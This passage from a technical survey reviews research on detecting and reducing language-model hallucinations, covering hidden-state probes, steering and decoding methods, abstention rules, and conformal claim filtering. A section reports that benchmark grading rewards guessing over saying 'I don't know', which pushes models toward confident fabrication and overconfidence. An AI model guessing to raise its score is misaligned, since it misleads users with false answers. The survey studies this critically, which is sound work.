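Probes trained on correctness avoid this fault but often transfer poorly. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for such probes on seven question sets. Linear probes on plain hidden states were hard to beat on familiar questions, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. Accuracy dropped on new question sets, especially when the format changed, for example from trivia to multiple choice. The drop was generally larger for more complex probes and smaller for some simpler inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely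 tokens. A developer who chooses a probe by its score on familiar questions may therefore choose one that transfers poorly.

### Marking invented names as they appear

A single score for a whole answer is of little use for a biography with dozens of claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because entities start and end at specific tokens. Atomic claims are harder to locate because extracting them usually requires rewording the text.

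To get training data, Obeso and colleagues had models answer LongFact questions and about ten times as many new ones, including questions about famous people, scientific citations and court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information to judge. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, which probably included some true but hard-to-find details.

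The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If those rates held for answers in which a fifth of the entities are invented, 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinations would be mislabelled. Random mistakes in the labels make a probe look less accurate than it is. But the same procedure labelled the test answers, so learning the procedure's systematic mistakes raises a probe's measured accuracy.

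Training has to allow for the fact that only part of a marked entity may be wrong. In "born in 2002", for instance, the error may be in the last two digits. The system therefore gives an entity the highest score of any of its tokens. If *y* is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction, training minimises

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i \, \ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

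The first sum covers every token *i*, and the second covers every entity *s*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the others. During training, *ω* rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from all the tokens at first and concentrates on the most informative token in each entity by the end.

A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

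| Test | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, mathematical reasoning | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data contained nothing from HealthBench or MATH, so the probes learned something that transfers. But the comparison with semantic entropy is uneven, because the probes learned from about 25,000 labelled answers, while semantic entropy uses no labels and had to be adapted to long text. The gap can disappear when answers are short, which suits the older measures. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92.

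An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported LongFact entities, the probe with adapters found 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, it would find about 14, miss about 6, and wrongly flag about 8 supported ones.

The adapters can change what the model writes, because they alter the same layers that produce the text. Obeso and colleagues reduced this effect by penalising any change in the model's token probabilities. With a moderate penalty, the adapted Llama 3.1 8B wrote almost the same text as before, and the probe's AUC on LongFact was still 0.89.

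Probes trained on long answers transferred better than probes trained on short ones. When tested on short answers, probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUC compared with probes trained on short answers. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 compared with probes trained on long answers, however many short answers the training included. This is inconvenient because short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long biographies.

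The probes also worked on other models' text. When a probe on one model was applied to answers written by another, its AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The reading model has no access to the writing model's internal uncertainty, so the probe must rely largely on something else, such as the reading model's stored knowledge or how obscure the entity is. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text written by larger models, which suggests that the reading model's knowledge matters.

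A final trial used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The system stopped an answer as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold, and replied that it didn't know. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for ordinary use.

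A probe for invented entities can also miss a false connection between real ones. If the chemist was born in Lund, "She was born in Uppsala" is false but contains no invented entity. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method isn't designed for them. The probe also scores a token only after the model has chosen it. A system could delete the token before the reader sees it, but would still need something better to write.

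### Following an error through long reasoning

Reasoning can be wrong even when the latest sentence adds no new mistake, as when a model misreads a date but does all its later arithmetic correctly. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained two probes. One estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the other whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Claude 4.5 labeled about 200,000 sentences of reasoning by three models on both points.

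The probes use a weighted average of the hidden states in the current sentence. The last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, since its hidden state can contain information from the whole sentence. Averaging the hidden states of everything written so far works poorly, because each new sentence changes the average less than the last.

The running score for the reasoning also takes the sentence score as an input. Training penalises a low running score when the sentence score is high, but not a high running score when the sentence score is low. An error can therefore raise the running score quickly. In one example, it came down only after several correct steps in a row.

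| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for errors in single sentences | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| AUC for the final verdict on the reasoning | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of the final verdict | 78% | 76% | 88% |
| Approximate accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | 73% | 67% | 52% |

The 78% accuracy for Llama is only slightly better than always predicting failure, because about 73% of its final answers were wrong. The verdicts on DeepSeek, the only one of the three models built for long reasoning, were much more informative.

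New errors also became harder to detect as the reasoning went on. For Llama, the AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the text to 0.82 in the last. Lu and colleagues suggest that the accumulated context makes a new error harder to distinguish from a normal step. They leave open how a system should use the signal to correct the reasoning.

### Warnings before the answer begins

Kossen and colleagues used probes to show that a hidden state can predict disagreement before the model writes anything. Predicting an actual error seems harder. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 TriviaQA questions with seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They read the hidden state at the end of the question and after each of the first four tokens of the answer.

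In the four models with more than a billion parameters, the probes at the end of the question had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.66. The average token probability of the finished answer, which needs no probe, reached 0.73 to 0.76 and beat the best probe at any of the five positions by 0.02 to 0.10. This comparison favours token probability, because it covers the whole answer while the probe reads one early point. Reading only one point also explains part of the contrast with Obeso and colleagues, whose probes read every token of an entity and were trained on far more examples.

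The probe's advantage is its early warning, which could let a system search for a source or decline to answer before writing anything. There is only weak evidence for Roy and colleagues' claim that the signal is strongest before the answer begins. The difference between that point and the fourth token was statistically significant in two of the seven models, and in only one after correcting for testing seven models.

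A warning at the start is most useful for short answers. In a biography, it would apply to the whole text without showing, for example, that the birth year is doubtful but the profession is not. A rule for use during writing would need a separate warning before each claim, which neither team tested.

### Steering towards true statements

Steering means controlling a model by changing its hidden states. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried this on the attention heads of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

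They took 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false, and trained one probe per head to tell them apart. Many heads did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The method selects the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model writes, shifts their output *x*:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \sigma \, \theta$$

Here *θ* is a direction associated with true answers, *σ* is how much the activations normally vary along it, and *α* sets the strength. The direction can come from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

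The case for steering rested on the probes being about 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers the model wrote. Li, Patel and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model contained true information that was not reaching the text. But some of the gap arises simply because judging a supplied answer as true or false is easier than writing one, and guessing alone is right about 50% of the time.

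On TruthfulQA, the method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. For LLaMA 7B itself, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 30.5 to 42.3. But Huang points out that the same model became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 22%. Applying the method more strongly also made the answers more truthful but less helpful, partly because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

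The direction came from TruthfulQA questions, so the test measures success at avoiding one kind of error, common misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues found smaller gains on three other question sets. They say the method is nowhere near sufficient for ensuring truthful answers.

### Comparing layers and skipping them

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the differences between a model's layers instead of training probes. They applied the model's output step to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In LLaMA 7B, predictions for words such as "the" settled by the middle layers, while predictions for names and dates kept changing until near the last layer. Chuang and colleagues inferred that the later layers add factual knowledge. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays about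 the same across layers, while that of "Olympia", the right answer, rises.

DoLa favours tokens whose probability has risen. At each step it finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. If *q*₁(*v*) is the final probability of token *v* and *q*₀(*v*) its probability at that earlier layer, the new probability is

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto \frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}$$

A token is eligible only if the final layer makes it at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token. The method resembles context-aware decoding, but it compares two layers instead of prompts with and without a document.

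| Year | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 1915 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1921 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, DoLa selects 1915 even though the final layer gives 1912 a higher probability. This is an improvement if the later layers have retrieved the correct year, but Huang notes that a probability can also rise across layers because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake.

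The next table shows the results on TruthfulQA, in percentages. "Refused" is the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | True | Informative | Refused | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
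| LLaMA 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

The combined score rose by 14 points for the smallest model and 17 for the 33-billion-parameter one, but for different reasons. The smallest model made fewer false statements, while the 33-billion-parameter model mainly stopped refusing to answer. For every 1,000 questions, the larger model gave 174 more answers that were both true and informative, and 61 more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does.

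Newer models have benefited less from these methods. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, DoLa lowered the combined TruthfulQA score of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.4 to 39.3 and the FActScore of Qwen2.5 7B from 40.7 to 28.6. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested both DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention on Llama 3 8B. DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all nine tests, and Inference-Time Intervention did worse on eight. Both teams were promoting their own methods, and Li, You and colleagues used default settings throughout. Still, developers can't assume that the 2023 gains will carry over to a current model.

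Li, You and colleagues' own method, DeLask, starts from nearly the opposite idea, that some of the later layers introduce errors. They concluded this after finding that removing those layers improved TruthfulQA scores. DeLask measures how each layer changes the predicted probabilities. If a layer's change largely reverses the previous layer's, DeLask mixes that layer's hidden state with the previous one, which partly undoes the reversal.

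Llama 3 8B improved only slightly, from 39.7% to 41.7% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and from 71.6% to 72.7% on TriviaQA. The 41.7% came from the best of five thresholds tried on TruthfulQA, and the other four gave between 39.9% and 40.9%. The formula is meant to skip more of a layer when the reversal is stronger, but at the best setting it always mixes the two states almost equally.

DoLa amplifies the changes that the later layers make, while DeLask cancels some of them. Both methods improved results in their own papers' tests, so it is too simple to say that facts, or errors, generally arise in the later layers.

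### Testing whether a signal gives control

A probe can detect a property that accompanies errors without causing them. Huang recommends several controls for steering experiments, including shifting the model's internal state by the same amount in a random direction. If the random shift helps just as much, the improvement is not evidence that the chosen direction represents truth.

Roy and colleagues tested whether the direction their probes had found could correct errors. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's hidden state at the end of the question. They tried three positive and three negative strengths on each of seven models, for 42 combinations. Steering corrected none of the roughly 2,400 wrong answers the models had given in total.

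This result shows at least that a useful detector doesn't automatically provide a way to fix what it detects. But the experiment was narrow, since the largest model had 7 billion parameters and each shift affected only one layer at one position, whereas Inference-Time Intervention shifts many heads at every token. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a broader intervention might work.

A correction rate of exactly zero is also surprising. In Kim, Gal and colleagues' tests, rewording a question often turned a wrong answer into a right one, so even an arbitrary disturbance should correct a few errors. Roy and colleagues reported zero even when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, where some wrong answers should turn right by chance. The steering may have damaged the answers, or the test may have been faulty. Comparing the results with those from a random shift would have helped show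 which.

Better results come from Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. Their method, USteer, has no fixed direction for truth. At each token and at several upper layers, it finds the token that the layer currently favours and measures how closely the hidden state points towards it. If *z* is the hidden state, rescaled for the output step, and *w* is the list of output weights for the favoured token, the measure is

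$$g(z) = \frac{(w \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

The system then moves the hidden state a small step in the direction that raises *g* fastest. This direction depends on the current text. The method needs no training or labels.

| Test | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9 → 54.1 | 77.7 → 79.2 |
| StrategyQA, yes/no questions needing several facts | 58.5 → 63.3 | 68.6 → 70.7 |
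| GSM8K | 34.2 → 36.2 | 79.9 → 81.0 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice mathematics | 37.8 → 39.4 | 54.7 → 55.1 |

All eight accuracies rose, though some of the gains were tiny. The largest, on StrategyQA, was 11 more correct answers out of 229 questions, and the smallest, on AQuA, was one. The evidence is firmer on CommonsenseQA, where Liu and colleagues repeated the test with random sampling. The smaller model gained 2 to 3 points at every temperature from 0.2 to 1. The method added only 2–6% to the time per token.

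Accuracy improved most on Llama's least confident answers, rising by 14.4 percentage points for the lowest-confidence 5%, compared with 2.6 points overall. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce errors made with high confidence.

So steering can correct some errors, but these are mostly errors in reasoning, where a small push early in a calculation can change the later steps and the answer. Recalling the chemist's birth year doesn't involve a series of steps that a push could change. If the upper layers favour 1912, USteer makes the model more confident of 1912, whether or not that year is correct.

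### Scoring tokens before choosing one

DESCAPE, a method from Ryu and colleagues, uses a probe's predictions to penalise candidate tokens, without changing the model's hidden states. The probe estimates *δ*, the amount by which a token's log-probability would fall without a certain group of middle layers (layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B). Training the probe requires running the model with those layers' main knowledge-storing parts switched off, but it doesn't require truth labels.

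Each candidate token *v* gets the score

$$\log p(v) - 0.5\max(0,\, \delta - 3) + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[0.5 \le \delta < 3]$$

The last term is a bonus of 0.3 for tokens with a moderate *δ*. Suppose the token 1912 has a probability of 0.6 and a *δ* of 5, while 1915 has a probability of 0.2 and a *δ* of 2. The penalty in effect multiplies the first probability by 0.37, which gives 0.22. The bonus multiplies the second by 1.35, which gives 0.27, so 1915 now scores higher. The system uses these scores in a beam search with five partial answers.

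A *δ* of 3 means that the middle layers make a token about 20 times as probable. The method treats such an increase as a warning sign, but correct facts also depend on these layers. An obscure fact that the model has learned well might need an equally large increase, and the method would then penalise the right answer. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that such false alarms can occur.

Llama's FActScore rose substantially, but exact matches on the Google Search questions fell sharply. Much of that fall seems to be due to format, because answers tend to be longer with DESCAPE and an exact match requires the reference answer and nothing else. The F1 score on the same questions, which gives credit for shared words, fell only from 25.2 to 23.4. When Ryu and colleagues told the model to give just the name or short phrase, exact matches with DESCAPE rose by 13 points. On TriviaQA, exact matches rose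 from 35.7% to 39.8% even without that instruction.

On TruthfulQA, Llama's combined score rose from 44.4 to 48.5. Its answers became more informative (69.9% to 78.2%) but not more truthful (62.9% to 62.0%), as with DoLa on LLaMA 33B. Replacing the probe's estimate with the real *δ* gave a lower combined score, 46.7, which suggests that the gain didn't come from measuring *δ* accurately.

The large FActScore gain is also uncertain. In a pilot test on 100 biographies, Llama scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus off and 61.6 with both on. In that test, the internal signal added about 4 points, far less than the 20-point rise in the main test.

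## Leaving out what cannot be supported

When a check flags a claim as doubtful and the system has nothing better to replace it with, the system can leave the claim out. This takes no new knowledge, so it works even for facts the model never learned. But no check is perfect, so the system will also leave out some true claims.

### Correcting, hedging, omitting and refusing

Suppose a draft of the chemist's biography contains "She was born in Uppsala in 1912" and a check casts doubt on the year. The system can correct the claim by replacing the year with another. It can hedge by writing "probably in 1912", which keeps the year but leaves the reader to judge whether it is right. It can omit the year and write "She was born in Uppsala". Or it can refuse the whole request and reply that it doesn't have enough information about her.

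Huang points out that an answer that gives a place but leaves out the date tells the reader more than a refusal does, and that a refusal rate for whole answers doesn't show whether a system gave such partial answers. Hedges are harder to score because graders could reasonably disagree about whether "probably in 1912" is an error if the person was born in 1915. Most tests therefore classify answers only as right, wrong or abstentions.

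### Coverage and error

Let *A* be the event that a system answers a question and *E* the event that it gives a wrong answer. Huang separates three quantities:

$$C = P(A), \qquad R_{\text{sel}} = P(E \mid A), \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = C \times R_{\text{sel}}$$

*C* is the coverage, *R*<sub>sel</sub> is the error rate among answered questions, and *R*<sub>joint</sub> is the error rate per question asked. The table shows four invented systems that use the same model on the same 100 questions.

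| System | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error among answered | Error per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Skips half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Skips the questions it doubts | 57 | 8 | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| Answers only the 20 it is surest of | 19 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Skipping half the questions at random halves the error per question, even if the system cannot recognise its errors. Random skipping does not, on average, change the error among answered questions, but that measure can also mislead. It ranks the last system as the best of the four, although that system gives only a third as many right answers as the one above it. A fair comparison needs equal coverage, or at least a statement of each system's coverage.

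*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions on which Obeso and colleagues had tried stopping answers with a probe. The older model, o4-mini, answered 97.4% of the questions, getting 20.6% of the full set right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini answered 36.8%, getting 16.0% of the full set right and 20.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini therefore made 73% fewer errors overall, but the share of answers that were wrong fell only from 79% to 57%.

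Most of that reduction came from answering fewer questions. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it answered only 36.8% of them, as GPT-5-mini did, it would have gotten 29.0% of all questions wrong and 7.8% right. GPT-5-mini got about twice as many right, so it was also choosing which questions to answer with some skill. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, the models had nearly the same accuracy, at 21.8% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% for o4-mini.

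### Abstaining when samples disagree

One simple rule is to abstain when too few of a model's samples agree. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Do I Really Know?* as a baseline for VeriFY, their method for training a model to check its own answers. The model answers once at temperature zero, then draws further samples at temperature 1. The system uses a consistency prompt to check whether each sample gives the same answer as the first. If at least half do, it returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

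The table shows the percentages of TriviaQA questions that each model answered rightly and wrongly, before and after applying the rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 → 54.9 | 32.2 → 6.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5 → 32.1 | 21.4 → 1.7 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 1.69 |
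| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5 → 50.0 | 40.8 → 16.4 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 → 74.0 | 22.0 → 11.3 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1 → 52.7 | 42.8 → 22.5 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 → 72.8 | 23.1 → 13.7 | 0.43 |

With Qwen2.5 3B, the rule removed 96% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. The larger model in each family lost fewer right answers than the smaller one, but it didn't always lose fewer for each wrong answer removed, because larger models also have fewer errors to remove. The last column depends more on the family than on the size. It also shows how harmful errors must be for the rule to be worth using. With Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer must do about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

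Disagreement alone may not explain the heavy losses. Altinisik and colleagues noticed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often could not reliably judge whether two answers matched, and they suggest using a stronger model as the judge. With Gemma 3 12B, the problem was instead that the rule let through 59% of its wrong answers, which would be expected if many of its errors repeat across samples.

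Kalai and colleagues tried a similar rule on four leading models in February 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 28 → 13 |
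| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 47 → 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 45 → 37 |

All four models withheld more wrong answers than right ones, and GPT-5 withheld more than four wrong answers for each right one. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, even though they agreed with a second attempt. Newer models may perform differently.

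### How errors arise in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, offers a two-part explanation of why models don't abstain more often if it helps this much. Kalai and colleagues first argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

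The proof compares writing with a true-or-false test. Half the statements on the test are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. Let 𝓔 be the set of plausible false statements and 𝓥 the set of valid ones, including honest replies of "I don't know". The model's verdict is "true" if its probability for a statement is above 1/|𝓔|, and "false" otherwise. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err<sub>test</sub> is its error rate on the test, then

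$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where *δ* compares the model's output with the training distribution. It is the difference between the shares of each that lie above the 1/|𝓔| threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake on the test:

- **A false statement above the threshold.** The model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|𝓔|, but it makes up only 1/(2|𝓔|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the false output as to the test errors.
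- **A true statement below the threshold.** If *δ* is small, about as much of the model's output lies below the threshold as of the training distribution. Little of that output can be true, because each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|𝓔|. The rest has to be false.

Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model's probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions, and training would make that change.

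For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |𝓥|/|𝓔| is tiny. If the birthdays follow no pattern and the model has never seen them, it can't tell true ones from false ones, and the formula implies most of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so spelling mistakes are rare.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model hallucinates, using the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing had used such one-off cases to estimate how often the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will not have seen roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later, so it should hallucinate at least about 20% of the time when asked for a birthday.

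The exact result is weaker than that summary. If *s* is the share of one-off facts and *N* the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With *s* = 20% and a million examples, this guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, even if *δ* is zero. With 100 million examples it guarantees 18%.

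Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references to them, so facts that appear only once in the training text can't be the whole explanation. The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it has a large *δ*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain.

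*Innovation* (2026) explains that an older version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but it takes that division as given and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

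### Grading that rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

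Kalai and colleagues propose changing the established tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. With a probability of 0.6 for 1912, a model should give the chemist's birth year at the first threshold, for an expected score of 0.2. At the second threshold its expected score would be −0.6, so it should abstain.

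In the 2026 experiment, stating the scoring rule removed the conflict between accuracy and caution. Under ordinary grading, abstaining when samples disagreed lowered the accuracy of all four models. With the rule stated, the version with the consistency step scored higher at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy, because the instructions there forbade abstaining and the model used its two samples to pick the better answer instead.

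The experiment also showed that the models were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency step, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

Some objections concern the proposal itself. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a model could learn to follow the rule on tests and still guess in ordinary use. The theory counts a biography with one false claim as an error, the same as one with 20, so it is a poor guide to when to omit a single detail. The evidence on incentives is also indirect. The review shows that tests reward guessing, and the experiment shows that different scoring would favour a more cautious system, but neither examines whether new scoring would lead developers to build one.

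### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the further assumption that a model told the threshold will apply it. The main experiment put 1,000 short questions to 12 model versions, taken from different stages of training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, all 12 scored below a program that always abstains. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

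The models therefore reacted to the wording and hardly at all to the number. Without the extra line, raising the threshold even reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions.

These models might have lacked a usable estimate of their own confidence. To test this, Moon gave them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to answer or abstain. The models only had to compare two numbers, but their average response to the threshold was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

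Larger models respond more to the threshold, though imperfectly. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the threshold rose. But Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o (2024) abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%. Training may help, but the 7-billion-parameter model that Moon trained on examples with four thresholds still failed a test specified in advance, even though it answered less often as the threshold rose.

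A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model, so that raising it can't increase coverage. In Moon's version, the model answers every question, and the system then prompts it separately to judge whether the answer is correct. The system uses labelled examples to convert that judgment into a probability that the answer is correct, and shows the answer only if the probability exceeds the threshold. When the labels came from the test questions, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. When the labels came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the method did worse than that line at 0.75.

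### Deleting claims below a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply an outside threshold to the separate claims of a long answer. Their method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to put a limit on a system's error rate without assuming anything about how the system works. It has two stages, calibration and use:

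1. The model writes answers to a set of calibration prompts. The system splits each answer into claims and scores them, for example by their agreement with further samples.
2. People or a trusted checker mark each claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the system finds the lowest safe threshold, at which deleting every claim with that score or a lower one leaves no false claim.
4. It sorts these thresholds and picks one according to the permitted error rate.
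5. For a new prompt, it deletes every claim that scores at or below the chosen threshold.

Suppose one calibration answer contains these claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.98 | Yes |
| She was Swedish | 0.92 | Yes |
| She studied in Berlin | 0.80 | No |
| She was born in 1912 | 0.60 | Yes |
| She had three children | 0.30 | No |

The lowest safe threshold is 0.80, because the claim about Berlin has to go. The correct birth year goes with it.

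If there are *n* calibration answers and the permitted error rate is *α*, the system takes the threshold at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and a limit of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so the system uses the 90th smallest threshold.

To see why this works, suppose we also knew the new answer's lowest safe threshold. If the new prompt is of the same kind as the calibration prompts, that threshold is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 thresholds. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, and in those cases no false claim survives. Because deleting claims never makes the remaining ones false, Mohri and Hashimoto can also show that the chance is at most 91%, so the method doesn't delete much more than it needs to.

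In Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 tests with GPT-4, filtering raised the share of fully correct biographies from about 30% to 80%. The share of fully correct answers rose from 78% to 93% on questions from Google Search and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. They report that the filtered answers kept most of the original claims.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% applies to whole answers, which is a strict standard for long texts. If each remaining claim had an independent 99% chance of being true, an answer with 40 claims would be entirely correct only 67% of the time. A long biography may therefore have to leave out many claims to reach 90%.

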